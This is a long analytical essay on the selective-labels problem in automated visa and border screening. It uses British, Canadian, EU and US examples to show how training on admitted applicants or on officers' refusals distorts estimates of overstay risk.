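# Selective labels and self-confirming refusals in automated visa and border screening

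## How visa screening works and which results it can observe

Visa screening is how a state checks foreign nationals before it allows them to travel to its territory. Citizens of some countries need no visa for a short visit, but others must apply in advance. The officer who reads an application for a visit visa has to predict what the applicant will do, above all whether they will leave when the visa expires. Authorities in Britain, Canada and the Netherlands, among others, use software to sort applications before an officer decides them, and much of that software relies on records of earlier applicants. These records are incomplete because an authority can find out, more or less well, what people did after it admitted them, but not what the people it refused would have done. It therefore has no direct way to tell a sound refusal from a mistaken one.

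### From the application form to the exit record

The British procedure is the easiest to follow from start to finish because inspectors examined it in detail in 2025. *An inspection of overstayers*, by the chief inspector of borders (Tuckett, 2026), describes how staff at the Home Office, the interior ministry, handle an application and which databases they use.

Suppose a woman applies for a standard visit visa, which allows a stay of up to six months. On the form she gives the purpose of her trip, her job, her finances, her family ties and her earlier travel. She attaches bank statements and perhaps a letter of invitation, and gives her fingerprints. The application goes into a casework system, which copies the details to a central visa database within a day. That database holds all applications from the overseas visa centres, including old ones, so an officer can check whether an earlier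 application failed and why. A separate biometric system keeps her fingerprints for ten years.

Staff must then run a fixed set of checks. They compare the applicant's fingerprints with police and immigration records, and her personal details with border alerts and past applications. These checks reveal a refusal from several years ago, and should also reveal a known overstay.

The next step is triage, which sorts undecided applications by how much scrutiny they will get. A program called the Complexity Application Routing Solution (CARS) compares the applicant's details with more than 200 risk profiles and sends the file to a "non-complex" or "complex" queue. Between January 2024 and June 2025, it sent 21.2% of about 4.2 million visit applications to the complex queue. Junior officers have a target of 35 to 80 non-complex decisions a day, depending on the group of countries, while more senior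 officers have a target of 22 to 35 complex ones. In a seven-hour day, these targets allow five to twelve minutes for each non-complex application and twelve to nineteen for each complex one.

The officer weighs the applicant's circumstances and may ask colleagues to verify a document or interview her. In the same eighteen months, 36,263 document checks on visit applications got no response. If no response arrives within three days, staff send a reminder. After three more days without one, they record "unable to verify", and the officer decides on the available evidence.

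If the officer grants the visa, the airline, ferry company or Channel Tunnel operator sends passenger data to the Home Office when the applicant arrives and when she leaves, and a matching system called Initial Status Analysis compares those movements with the dates on her visa. If the officer refuses the visa, the file ends with the refusal and the reasons for it.

### What the software does

Automated tools approve routine cases, send cases to officers, or flag cases for closer scrutiny, and one tool may do more than one of these.

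Every automatic decision on the Canadian immigration department's public list, *Uses of technology across the department*, is an approval. One tool approves the eligibility of routine visitor-visa applications from abroad, and an officer then assesses admissibility and makes the final decision. For the electronic travel authorisation, a lighter permit for visa-exempt travellers, software makes the final decision in some cases.

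CARS is a routing tool, and several Canadian tools likewise assign files to officers according to their "file properties". Flagging adds a warning or advice. A risk flag is a mark that a triage system puts on an application to call for closer scrutiny. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Information Supported Decision*, an entry in the Dutch government's register of algorithms, describes a tool that compares each short-stay application with profiles of similar past applications and advises the officer how intensively to examine it. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a report for the campaigning organisation Open Rights Group, lists a British tool that marks possible sham marriages with a red or green light. Routing and flagging are hard to separate, because both can affect scrutiny. The Home Office maintains that CARS is not a decision-making tool, and the inspectors accepted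 that it saves effort, but Tuckett notes that the choice of queue affects how much scrutiny an application receives.

Most of these tools apply if-then rules, such as giving a particular piece of advice when the purpose of travel and the place of application match a profile. Of the 18 approval and triage tools on the Canadian list, 11 use rules that officers alone developed. The other seven also use what the department calls advanced analytics, which roughly means that machine learning derives some of the rules from past files. Simple rules can also come from past files, so this difference matters less than it may seem. The Dutch ministry draws up its profiles after analysing historical data. The British profiles are based mainly on records of asylum claims by people who had received visas and records of refusals for false statements, false documents or undisclosed facts.

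Governments justify the tools by the volume of applications, the need for consistency and the risk of fraud. Britain received more than 2.75 million visit applications in the year to June 2025, and in July of that year the equivalent of about 1,670 full-time officers worked on them, or about 1,650 applications per officer per year. The Home Office says CARS helps it use those officers as efficiently as possible. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs argues that officers cannot look up all the relevant information by hand, that the tool's advice lets them work faster and more carefully, and that applications are handled more objectively when the process doesn't rely on one officer's judgement alone. Canada has a separate tool for spotting trends in fraud. These are serious reasons. British inspectors found, for example, that personal preference influenced whether officers sent visit applications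 for interview, and a common rule can reduce such inconsistency.

### Four possible results, two of them visible

A label is the recorded information that a model learns to predict or that staff use to calculate a rule, such as an asylum claim on file. An outcome is what a person does after admission, such as leaving on time, overstaying or claiming asylum. A label may not match the outcome, because the record can be wrong or can describe something other than the person's conduct.

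Crossing the officer's decision with what the applicant would do once in the country gives four cases.

| | Would keep to the conditions of the visa | Would break them |
|---|---|---|
| **Admitted** | Correct admission. On file: a departure in time | Mistaken admission. On file: a late or missing departure or, as the Home Office tends to see it, an asylum claim |
| **Refused** | Mistaken refusal. On file: a refusal | Correct refusal. On file: a refusal |

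The two entries in the bottom row are the same, and poor record-keeping is not the only reason. The Home Office refused 553,632 visit visas in the year to June 2025, and its files don't show how many of those refusals were mistaken. The number could be anywhere from zero to 553,632, and the files would be identical. For the 2,218,947 visas issued in the same year, exit records can, at least in principle, show how many people complied. The foreword to the inspection report describes this difference mildly, saying that it is "hard to prove" whether refusals work, while the trouble that follows from some grants is easier to see.

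Some refused applicants later receive a visa, and their outcomes can then be observed. When a woman reapplies and succeeds, however, the outcome is for a later trip and follows another officer's decision that she is acceptable, so she now counts as an approved applicant. On some routes, applicants can also ask for an administrative review. Between January 2024 and June 2025, these reviews overturned 4,229 refusals of people applying from abroad. Of these, 391 concerned short-term students of English, and managers told inspectors that a "very high percentage" of that group went on to claim asylum. This is evidence that officers had judged some of those applicants correctly, but it is weak evidence about refusals in general, because only people who think a caseworker made an error ask for a review, and only some of them win.

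### How authorities measure overstaying

The data in the top row are also incomplete. If a visa has expired and Initial Status Analysis finds neither a departure nor any further permission to stay, it gives the person the status "probable overstayer". The most recent exit figures available to the inspectors covered April 2019 to March 2020 and about 1.9 million expired visas. In 95.2% of cases the holder had left in time, in 0.4% the holder had left late, and in 4.4%, or some 84,000 people, the system could not match a departure. Even if every match was right, the true rate of overstaying could lie anywhere between 0.4% and 4.8%, a twelvefold range.

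Departures can go unrecorded for ordinary reasons. People leave through Ireland, with which Britain has no routine immigration controls, or hold two nationalities and travel out on the other passport. Airlines also send wrong data, and one operator mixed up Niger and Nigeria. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) has the same gaps in its migration data. According to the ONS's *FOI reference*, a 2026 reply to a freedom-of-information request, a missing departure may mean missing data, a person lawfully waiting for a decision on a new application, or a genuine overstay, and telling these apart is difficult. In estimating long-term migration, the ONS has assumed that people with no recorded departure left when their visas ended, whereas the Home Office system treats a missing departure as a probable overstay.

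Tuckett describes a traveller who flew from Dublin to England and back in June 2023 on a six-month visa, and later that year changed planes in Britain on journeys between Dublin and India. She never overstayed, but the system listed her as a probable overstayer from the day after her visa expired in December 2023 until October 2024, and the Home Office sent her a notice that she was liable to removal. When officials contacted 500 potential overstayers in a trial, a quarter had already left the country. The Home Office indicated that its exit data since 2020 were too inaccurate to publish, and it leaves overstaying out of its risk profiles for the same reason. It is building a replacement system, which will still miss some departures through Ireland.

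British officials therefore rely on asylum claims, which one senior manager valued for their "measurability". A claimant gives fingerprints, the biometric system matches them to the earlier visa, and the visa teams receive a weekly report. If the claim comes within twelve months of the visa, the teams assume that the holder never meant to comply. The record doesn't establish this, since conditions in the home country can change after the visa is issued. The records are also incomplete. Inspectors examined 100 files of visa holders to whom the Home Office had sent removal notices for overstaying. 85 of the files contained an asylum claim, but staff had updated only 56 of the 100 entries in the visa database to show a claim or an overstay.

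### The European Entry/Exit System

The European Union has tried to solve the measurement problem with a single database, the Entry/Exit System (EES). It covers non-EU nationals on short stays in 29 European countries, whether or not they need a visa. According to the European Commission's *Entry/Exit System (EES)* (2026), it stores each traveller's name, travel document, fingerprints and facial image, the date and place of every entry and exit, and any refusal of entry. The system started on 12 October 2025 and replaced passport stamps at the external borders on 10 April 2026. From then on, it was meant to detect overstayers automatically by counting their days against the limit of 90 in any 180-day period.

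The Entry/Exit System (EES) has not yet produced a reliable overstay rate. eu-LISA (2026), the agency that runs the database, reported 19,985 refusals of entry for the first quarter of 2026 but no overstayers. Many crossings were still not recorded in the system, so the automatic calculation of stays was unreliable and authorities were legally required to disregard it. According to The Connexion's *EES flags nearly 7,000 Schengen overstayers since launch* (2026), figures the Commission released in May show that border guards had turned away about 30,000 people by 20 April, nearly 7,000 of them as overstayers, though some of the 7,000 may have used up their allowed days without exceeding them. These figures count people stopped at the border, so they cannot be used to calculate the share of visitors who overstay.

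Gaps remain after full deployment. In August, Macdonald (2026) reported in *EES faces more operational constraints at checkpoints* that authorities were switching the system off when passenger numbers overwhelmed it. In November, Pasola described the novelist's case in *Flawed EU border checks threaten author Jojo Moyes with two-year travel ban*, an article for the British consumer organisation Which?. Moyes had spent 23 days in the Schengen area in six months, but the system had no proper record of her exit from Portugal in May. In October, a French border officer told her that she had overstayed and risked a ban and a €10,000 fine if she came back before sorting it out. Dozens of readers had written to Which? with similar stories. Complaints to a consumer organisation cannot establish how common the fault is, but they do show that a missed exit makes a compliant visitor look like an overstayer.

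Engineers can repair faults like these, and good exit records would let an authority count its mistaken admissions. British risk teams already review the files of visa holders who later claimed asylum, and email the officer if they find an error. Nobody can do the same for a refused applicant who stayed at home, because she has no entry to match with an exit. The only new fact on her file is the refusal, which may influence the next officer or risk profile. It is therefore unclear whether such a system can discover that it refuses the wrong people.

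## Selective labels: outcomes recorded only for people who were admitted

Data are selectively labelled when an earlier decision determines whose outcome gets recorded. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named the problem and used bail as the example. A court finds out whether a defendant returns for his hearing only if a judge released him, just as a visa authority finds out whether a visitor leaves on time only if an officer admitted her. Judges don't release people at random, so the behaviour of released defendants is a poor guide to how detained ones would have behaved.

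### The rate on file and the rate that matters

The formal statement uses four symbols. X is the recorded information about the applicant, such as her age, job, nationality and earlier travel. U is the unobservables, meaning what the officer saw but the records leave out, such as how she answered questions at interview. D is the decision to admit or refuse. Y is the outcome, which in this section is 1 if she overstays after admission and 0 if she leaves on time. The officer can use both X and U, while a model built from the records can use only X. The records include Y only where D = admit.

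An authority that wants to know how risky a type of applicant is needs

P(Y = 1 if admitted | X),

which is the share of all applicants with file X who would overstay if the authority let every one of them in. Its records yield only

P(Y = 1 | X, D = admit),

the share who overstayed among those whom officers chose to admit. A model trained on such records answers the wrong question, as De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out. In the visa case, it estimates how often people overstay when an officer has already judged that they won't.

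Suppose officers admit a share *a* of the applicants with file X. Let *p* be the overstay rate among those admitted, and *q* the rate at which those refused would have overstayed. The rate for all applicants with file X is then *a* × *p* + (1 − *a*) × *q*, which differs from *p* by (1 − *a*) × (*q* − *p*). The difference is zero if officers admit everyone, or if admitted and refused applicants with the same file carry the same risk. Statisticians call the second condition "missing at random", meaning that among people with the same file, whether someone was admitted is unrelated to whether they would overstay. It would hold if officers chose between such people by chance, or on impressions unrelated to overstaying. An authority can calculate *a* and *p* from its own records, but not *q*.

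### Two worlds with identical records

Suppose 1,000 applicants have files that look alike, with the same kind of job, similar savings and no earlier travel. Officers interview them all, admit 600 and refuse 400. Of the 600 admitted, 18 (3%) overstay.

In world A, 20% of the refused applicants would have overstayed. In world B, 3% of them would have.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted | 600 | 600 |
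| Overstayed after admission | 18 | 18 |
| Refused | 400 | 400 |
| Refused, and would have overstayed | 80 | 12 |
| Refused, and would have left on time (mistaken refusals) | 320 | 388 |
| Overstay rate if officers had admitted all 1,000 | 9.8% | 3% |
| Expected overstays if officers had picked the 600 by lot | about 59 | 18 |

The authority's files cover the top three rows, which are the same in both worlds. The officers' judgment was good in world A, where a lottery would have let in about 59 overstayers instead of 18. In world B it was no better than a lottery. The difference lies in U. Perhaps officers in world A noticed that some applicants could not describe their supposedly planned trip, while officers in world B reacted to nervousness unrelated to overstaying.

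Even in world A, four out of five refused applicants would have gone home on time. Good judgment here means telling higher risks from lower ones, so most refusals under a policy based on it can still be mistaken. It is a political question whether preventing 80 overstays justifies turning away 320 visitors who would have complied.

A model trained on these files gives every such applicant a 3% risk in either world, which implies 30 overstays per 1,000 applicants. If the authority relied on the model, dropped the interview and admitted all 1,000, there would be 30 overstays in world B but 98 in world A. Selective labels alone can therefore make a system too lenient, because the people whom skilled officers refuse look safer than they are. Counting the refusals themselves as evidence of risk pushes the system towards being too strict. The records would equally fit a third world in which the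 officers refused the lower-risk applicants and only 1% of those refused would have overstayed. Without any assumption about *q*, the number of overstayers among the 1,000 could range from 18 to 418.

Testing a model on admitted applicants doesn't help us tell which of these worlds we are in, and research on cardiac arrest shows the same difficulty with real data. When doctors withdraw life support from a comatose patient, the patient dies, and nobody learns whether he would have woken up. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,497 comatose cardiac arrest patients. For 1,429 of them, treatment decisions or another fatal complication made it impossible to know whether they would have recovered. Models that ranked the other patients about equally well could still give these 1,429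 substantially different chances of recovery.

Some fairness measures fail completely when outcomes are recorded only for people who were admitted. One common test compares the admission rates of people who would comply across groups. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that this test always finds a disparity of zero if the analyst uses only accepted people. Everyone in that data was admitted, so the admission rate for compliant people is 100% for every nationality, however unfairly officers treated the applicants they refused.

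### Small samples, noisy labels and changing populations

With more data, the authority could estimate the overstay rate among admitted applicants more precisely, but it still could not determine the rate among all applicants. With 600 admitted applicants, chance alone leaves the underlying overstay rate among such admissions somewhere between roughly 2% and 5%. With 600,000 admitted out of a million, the authority would know that rate to within a twentieth of a percentage point. But the true rate for all applicants would still be 9.8% in world A and 3% in world B, and the authority's files would be identical in both.

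Noisy labels are mistaken records of something that happened, such as the Home Office's listing of a traveller as still in the country after they had left. Better exit records would correct those mistakes, but they would not supply the missing outcomes of people who never arrived. Noise and selective labels often occur together because the outcomes recorded for admitted people can be wrong, while refused people have no recorded outcomes.

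Populations also change over time. After a coup or a currency crisis, applicants from a country may become more likely to overstay, and a model trained on earlier years will underestimate the risk. If officers keep admitting some of these applicants, their outcomes will show the change within a year or so. Selective labels also create a mismatch between the people in the training data and the people the model has to judge, and De-Arteaga and colleagues class them as a special case of sample selection bias. But the authority's own decisions cause this mismatch, and it lasts as long as officers keep deciding in the same way.

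An analyst must also decide how to handle the 400 refusals. Leaving them out produces selection bias, since the remaining sample doesn't represent all applicants, but keeping them in requires assigning outcomes to people who had none. *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2025) treats this as a separate problem, which it calls label indeterminacy.

In the later *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, Steging and Zbiegień (2026) used 90,732 Pennsylvania court cases to measure how much the choice of how to handle missing outcomes matters. Defendants who were denied bail stayed in jail until the hearing, so only 0.01% of them have a failure to appear on record. Taken at face value, these records make the defendants judges trusted least look the most reliable. A visa database has the same problem, since refused applicants never overstay. They trained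 three kinds of model with five treatments of the detained defendants. One treatment accepted the recorded appearances, another assumed that every detained defendant would have failed to appear, and the others dropped these cases, reweighted the remaining ones or borrowed outcomes from similar released defendants. The choice of treatment changed the predictions more than the choice of model did. Each treatment depended on an assumption that nobody could check against the data.

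### Types of applicant whom nobody admits

The standard statistical correction is to reweight the people whose outcomes are known so that they also represent those whose outcomes are unknown. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two groups. Officers admit 900 from the first group, of whom 18 overstay, and 100 from the second, of whom 10 overstay. The overstay rate among the 1,000 people admitted is 2.8%. But each person admitted from the second group represents ten applicants, while each from the first represents only about 1.1. With those weights, the estimate is 20 overstayers in the first group and 100 in the second, or 6% of all 2,000 applicants. This estimate is correct if, within each group, the people refused would have overstayed at the same rate as the people admitted.

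Weighting fails if there is also a third group of 1,000 from which officers admit nobody, because that group has no admitted people to weight. The weight, which is one divided by the chance of admission, would also require dividing by zero. The overstay rate across all 3,000 applicants could be anywhere from 4%, if nobody in the third group would have overstayed, to 37%, if all of them would have.

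Overlap, also called positivity, is the condition that every type of applicant has some chance of being admitted. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that it rarely holds for selective labels, because the decision-maker is trying to predict the same outcome as the model. People whom every officer confidently expects to overstay are refused, so they never appear in the labelled data. Sometimes the law itself removes overlap. In New Hampshire, for instance, a person arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. A model will still produce a risk score for such people, but only by extending a pattern it found among others. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) states that doing this soundly requires strong assumptions about functional form. An example would be assuming that risk keeps rising with some feature of the file at the same rate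 beyond the range officers ever admit.

Estimates of overstay risk become unreliable even before the chance of admission reaches zero. If officers admit two people out of 1,000, each represents 500, and a single overstay changes the estimate by 50 percentage points. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, note that sharp thresholds have this effect in medicine, where doctors may test only patients with certain symptoms. The same reasoning counts against one of the main arguments for automated triage, that it makes decisions more consistent. When officers disagree about a type of applicant, some of those applicants get in and their outcomes become known. A common rule that reduces this disagreement also removes this source of evidence.

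De-Arteaga and colleagues proposed a partial remedy and tested it on data from the child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff decide which calls to investigate, and the county observes whether a child enters care within two years only for the calls it investigates. The data covered 83,311 referrals, with more than 800 variables for each. The researchers first built a model to predict the staff's decisions. Where the predicted chance of an investigation was below 5%, they assumed the staff were right and recorded that the child would not have entered care. They then trained a second model on the observed and assumed outcomes together.

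On the real data this made no difference to overall performance, probably because the staff were rarely that certain about screening a call out. The researchers also ran a simulation in which staff left many more cases uninvestigated and were always right to do so. A model trained only on the investigated cases did badly on the others, and tests confined to the investigated cases did not reveal it. This is good evidence that such a failure can stay hidden, but weaker evidence for the remedy, because the researchers assumed that the staff were right. That assumption would be hard to defend for visas. Officers may all refuse a type of applicant because they know something, or because they share a prejudice or follow the same instruction. De-Arteaga and colleagues left the case of shared misconceptions to later work.

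Reweighting also requires the "missing at random" condition, which can fail even where overlap is ample. Officers in the two-worlds example admit 60% of applicants, so each admitted person represents 1.67 applicants, and the 18 overstayers become 30 out of 1,000. The estimate is therefore 3% in both worlds, but it is correct only in B. An authority can detect missing overlap by searching its own files for types of applicant it never admits, but it has no such check for unobserved differences between admitted and refused applicants. In the Pennsylvania bail study, reweighting produced nearly the same predictions as dropping the detained defendants. That may mean there was little to correct, or that the data did not include what distinguished the detained defendants.

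This still holds in current theory. In their draft *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, dated October 2026, Liu, Molinari and Velez obtain a single answer about the best available trade-off between accuracy and fairness only by assuming that outcomes are missing at random and that strict overlap holds. Without those assumptions, they derive the range of answers that the data allow for particular measures of accuracy and fairness.

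### Origins in labour economics and credit scoring

Economists worked on this problem decades before computer scientists named it. Wages are recorded only for people who have jobs. If many women with low earning power stay out of work, a study of working women will misjudge what women in general could earn. Heckman (1979), in *Sample selection bias as a specification error*, showed that this distortion works like an omitted variable, because a regression on the selected sample leaves out a term reflecting how people came to be in it. His two-stage method first estimates each person's chance of being in the sample, then uses that estimate to calculate the missing term and adds it to the regression. Heckman applied the method to women's labour supply. He derived specific results by assuming that unrecorded influences follow a normal distribution, so the correction relies on an assumption about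 those influences in place of the missing data.

Lenders face almost the same problem as visa authorities. A bank learns whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid. Guessing these missing outcomes is called reject inference. Hand and Henley (1993), in *Can reject inference ever work?*, sorted the methods into those that extend a model of accepted applicants to rejected ones, those that use the distribution of rejected applicants' characteristics, and those that bring in supplementary information. They concluded that the distribution of rejected applicants' characteristics cannot help without further assumptions. For a visa authority, this means that even a complete and accurate file on every refused applicant would not show how many would have overstayed.

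Lakkaraju and colleagues asked whether a model could do better than judges who see things the model doesn't, and proposed to answer this by using differences in leniency between judges. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) reports that Bertsimas and Fazel-Zarandi extended this approach in 2022 to detention decisions in US immigration enforcement. Officials there decide whether to detain or release people who are already in the country, so the study is closely related to border control but doesn't cover visa refusals.

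### Borderline cases

Suppose Britain refuses a man a visa, Canada admits him a month later, and he leaves Canada on time. The Canadian record shows the outcome of Canada's decision, but for Britain's decision it is what Hand and Henley would call supplementary information. It deserves some weight because the man's job and savings are the same in both cases. But he may have relatives in Britain and none in Canada, which could make him more likely to overstay in Britain. A Canadian officer also approved him and might not approve others whom Britain refused, so his outcome may not be representative of theirs. The inference is stronger within the Schengen area. If France refuses a woman and Spain later admits her, a working Entry/Exit System would show whether she left the common territory on time, though on a later trip than the one France refused.

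When a review overturns a refusal and the applicant travels, her outcome becomes observable, so D in the definition has to mean the final decision. The reversal establishes that the refusal failed on review, but not that she would have gone home. Steging and Zbiegień faced this distinction with judgments from the European Court of Human Rights. They had 5,902 by ordinary chambers and only 191 by the Grand Chamber, which can depart from them. Treating an unreviewed judgment as correct assumes that the Grand Chamber would have agreed. A model trained on overturned visa refusals would likewise learn which refusals fail on review, and anything it learned about overstaying would be incidental.

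A refusal for a missing document involves no prediction at all. American statistics make it possible to see how common such refusals are, because officers must give the legal ground. Under section 214(b) of the immigration act, the applicant has failed to overcome the presumption that she intends to immigrate. Typical reasons, according to Mondaq's *Decoding 221g visa refusals*, an article on a legal news site, are weak ties to the home country or doubts about the purpose of the trip. Under section 221(g), the application is incomplete or still needs processing. The State Department's *Immigrant and Nonimmigrant Visa Ineligibilities* gives these figures for temporary visas in fiscal year 2024:

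| Ground | Applications found ineligible | Findings overcome |
|---|---|---|
| 214(b), intent to return not shown | 3,010,544 | 11,910 |
| 221(g), application incomplete or in process | 809,735 | 672,461 |

Findings overcome in one year may date from an earlier one, so the columns don't give exact success rates, but the difference between 221(g) and 214(b) is very large. According to the consular manual, as quoted by the American Immigration Lawyers Association (AILA), a 221(g) refusal ends when the applicant supplies further evidence or officials finish their processing. Neither event tests a forecast about the applicant's behaviour. The very small number for 214(b) doesn't show that officers predicted well either, because it counts changed decisions, not what applicants would have done.

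Both kinds of refusal leave the outcome missing, so both produce selective labels, but they differ in what an analyst may assume about *q*. If people forget documents for reasons unrelated to overstaying, those refused for a missing bank statement may be about as risky as similar people who were admitted, and many of them will get a visa later. A 214(b) refusal reflects an officer's doubt, which may or may not have been justified. If a database stores both simply as "refused", an analyst can't tell them apart.

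### Whether "would have overstayed" has a definite answer

One applicant has already arranged a job and a room in London and told his family that he isn't coming back. He would almost certainly overstay if admitted. Another sincerely intends to go home, but might stay if her employer went bankrupt while she was away or a cousin offered her work. If she never travels, there may be no fact about whether she would have overstayed.

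Researchers disagree about how to treat her case. Valdrighi and colleagues allow in a footnote that the label may exist for everyone but be hidden for those rejected, or may come into existence only when someone is accepted. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2025) draws on a philosophical view that locates indeterminacy in the world rather than in what people know about it. On that view, even a perfectly informed officer could not say what the second applicant would have done.

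Stated in terms of rates, the problem remains whether or not there is a definite fact about what each refused applicant would have done. To measure the share of people with file X who would overstay if admitted, an authority could admit all of them, or a random selection, and count the overstays. If each of the 400 refused applicants in world A had a 20% chance of overstaying, and there were no more definite fact about any of them, the expected number of mistaken refusals would still be 320. Without a more definite fact, though, any claim about what a particular person would have done is doubtful. Even where there is one, data can't establish such a claim without further assumptions, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes for defendants held before trial.

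Shen and colleagues dealt with this by using estimates from earlier clinical research, in which three to five specialists had judged how likely each of the 1,429 patients would have been to recover. They treat these estimates as expert belief, since specialists may disagree because of real uncertainty as well as error. An authority could ask experienced officers for similar estimates about refused applicants, but this adds a difficulty because the officers' predictions are what the authority wants to test.

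How an applicant would behave if admitted also depends on the length and conditions of the stay. In August 2025 the State Department began a pilot scheme, planned to last a year, that let consular officers require a bond of up to $15,000 from some visitors, including nationals of countries with high overstay rates (State Department, 2025). Those rates describe people whom officers had admitted earlier, mostly without a bond. A bond of that size may well persuade someone to leave who would otherwise have overstayed. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) calls this kind of influence of a decision on the outcome an intervention effect, and lists it separately from selective labels.

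Steging and Zbiegień observe that a defendant cannot readily challenge a label based on what he would have done on bail, because he can't demonstrate it. Similarly, a refused visitor can't prove that she would have gone home, though she can correct a wrong date or supply a missing bank statement.

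## Refusals used as evidence of risk

An authority that lacks outcomes for the people it refused can train a model on its own decisions instead. Every file ends with an approval or a refusal, so no label is missing, and developers can test the model on all applicants rather than only the admitted ones. But these labels don't describe what applicants did or would have done. The officer's refusal is a proxy label, a recorded fact that developers use in place of the outcome.

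### What a model predicts under each label

In the example of 1,000 applicants with similar files, officers refused 400. A model trained on the conduct of admitted people gives such a file a 3% risk of overstaying. A model trained on officers' decisions instead estimates P(D = refuse | X), the chance that an officer would refuse someone with this file, at 40%. Developers can also combine the two by counting a case as adverse if the officer refused the applicant or if the applicant was admitted and overstayed. If *a* is the share admitted and *p* is the overstay rate among them, the adverse rate is (1 − *a*) + *a* × *p*. In this example, that is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.03 = 41.8%.

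| Label | Estimated risk | True overstay rate if officers had admitted everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Overstays by admitted people | 3% | 9.8% in world A, 3% in world B |
| Officers' refusals | 40% | the same |
| Refusals and overstays combined | 41.8% | the same |

The combined figure matches the upper limit of 418 overstayers in 1,000, the highest number consistent with the records. Combining refusals with overstays therefore amounts to assuming that every refused applicant would have overstayed, whether or not the developers intend it.

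Both labels that include refusals also shift when officers change how they decide cases. If a new instruction leads officers to refuse 600 of the next 1,000 such applicants, the estimate from a model trained on decisions will rise from 40% to 60%, even though the applicants are no different.

Refusals are usually much more common than recorded breaches, so they dominate a label that combines the two. Suppose officers refuse 30% of applicants from one city, and 1% of those they admit overstay. From another city they refuse 5%, and 10% of those they admit overstay. The combined label gives the first city a risk of 30.7% and the second 14.5%, although admitted visitors from the second overstay ten times as often. The first city could still be riskier. If people refused from the second city would have overstayed at the same rate as those admitted, the ranking would be right as long as more than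 about 31% of those refused from the first would have overstayed. The files can't establish whether they would have, because people who were refused had no chance to overstay.

### How Canada learns its visitor-visa rules

Canada's triage of visitor visas is a well-documented example of a model trained on officers' decisions. According to the Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) page *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, a tool can scan past files to determine how likely an officer would be to approve a similar one. *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, an account by the immigration law firm Meurrens Law based largely on files released by the government, describes the same design. The software learns to predict a "target variable", which is whether the application is approved or refused.

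The department tried the system on online applications from China in 2017 and introduced it fully there in 2018, when it also began a pilot in India. In January 2022 it updated both models and added a third for all other countries, according to IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister.

Rules written by experienced officers first pick out applications that need an officer in any case, such as those suggesting a criminal record or a child travelling alone without a letter of consent. Machine-learned rules then sort the rest into three tiers. *Using Machine-Learning to Triage Canada's Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (Nalbandian, 2021) reports that only Tier 1 files get automatic approval of eligibility, meaning that the applicant meets the requirements for a visit. In Tiers 2 and 3, an officer assesses eligibility as well as admissibility, which covers matters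 such as security and crime.

The learned rules come from a decision tree. The software splits past files by one either/or fact at a time until it can class each group as approvals or refusals. It tries millions of combinations of facts, and the path to a sufficiently consistent group becomes a rule. *Fair process* (Tao, 2025), a thesis by an immigration lawyer, gives the thresholds from released documents. Tier 1 required an approval rate of 99%, Tier 3 in the Chinese model was built around a refusal rate of 40%, and Tier 2 took the rest. For China, five rules defined Tier 1 and another 159 rules sorted the remaining files. The department describes the tiers as levels of complexity, but in the Chinese model "highly complex" largely meant that officers had often refused files of that type.

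Accounts of the training data conflict. Nalbandian, who interviewed government employees, writes that the department selected applications approved between 2015 and 2017. Tao describes about three years of past applications, both approved and refused. Tao's account fits the design better, since software can't learn to separate approvals from refusals without examples of both. The 2018 peer review also supports it. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reviewers discussed refusals as a relatively small class in the data and considered ways to under-sample. If officers approve nine applications in ten, a model could be right 90% of the time by predicting approval for everyone. Under-sampling counters this by training on only some of the approvals, so refusals carry more weight.

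### What the assessments and checks covered

The National Research Council, a federal research body, carried out that peer review. It called the methodology "excellent", praised the decision tree for its transparency and endorsed retraining the models every three months. It also recommended experiments with more complex models, but the department kept the trees because they are easier to explain. Nalbandian objects that one part of the government was assessing another. The review's scope matters more here because, as Das and colleagues note, the reviewers mainly evaluated the modelling, not how officers decide. A tree can reproduce officers' decisions very well even if those decisions were wrong.

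The department published its algorithmic impact assessment, a questionnaire that Canadian federal bodies must complete for such systems, in January 2022. The peer review became public only in January 2025. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022), the portal entry for both documents, acknowledges that the review does not cover everything in the government's later directive on automated decisions. The assessment rated the system's overall impact as moderate, the second of four levels, and its effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". Only nine of its 65 questions about risk call for a long answer. Das and colleagues found that the assessment describes tests for bias, audit trails and logs of officers' overrides, but repeatedly notes that many of these materials are not public. It gives little detail about which features of an application the models use.

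As its main ongoing check, the department sends 10% of Tier 1 files each day to officers, who assess eligibility without knowing that the software has already approved them. According to Nalbandian, officers and software agreed in 99% of these cases from the launch until 19 February 2020. This is good evidence that the system wasn't approving many people whom officers would have refused. It provides no evidence about mistaken refusals, because the sample contains only files that the software approved. If officers wrongly refuse most applicants of some type, applicants of that type will not reach Tier 1 or appear in the sample. The 99% is also close to what the design guarantees, because developers chose Tier 1 rules that had produced 99% approval in the past.

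Conduct after admission does play some part. Nalbandian reports that the department tracks the "adverse behaviour" of people it admitted and uses it to decide whether to change the models. *Differential Outcomes in IRCC Decisions* (Bellissimo, 2022), a law firm's brief to a parliamentary committee, goes further and states that developers add data on "non-compliant" visitors when they retrain the model. If so, the Canadian label combines past decisions with some later conduct. The added data can correct the label in only one direction, because a breach can show that an approval was mistaken, but refused applicants have no comparable record that could show the same of a refusal.

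### Whether a tool that only approves can do harm

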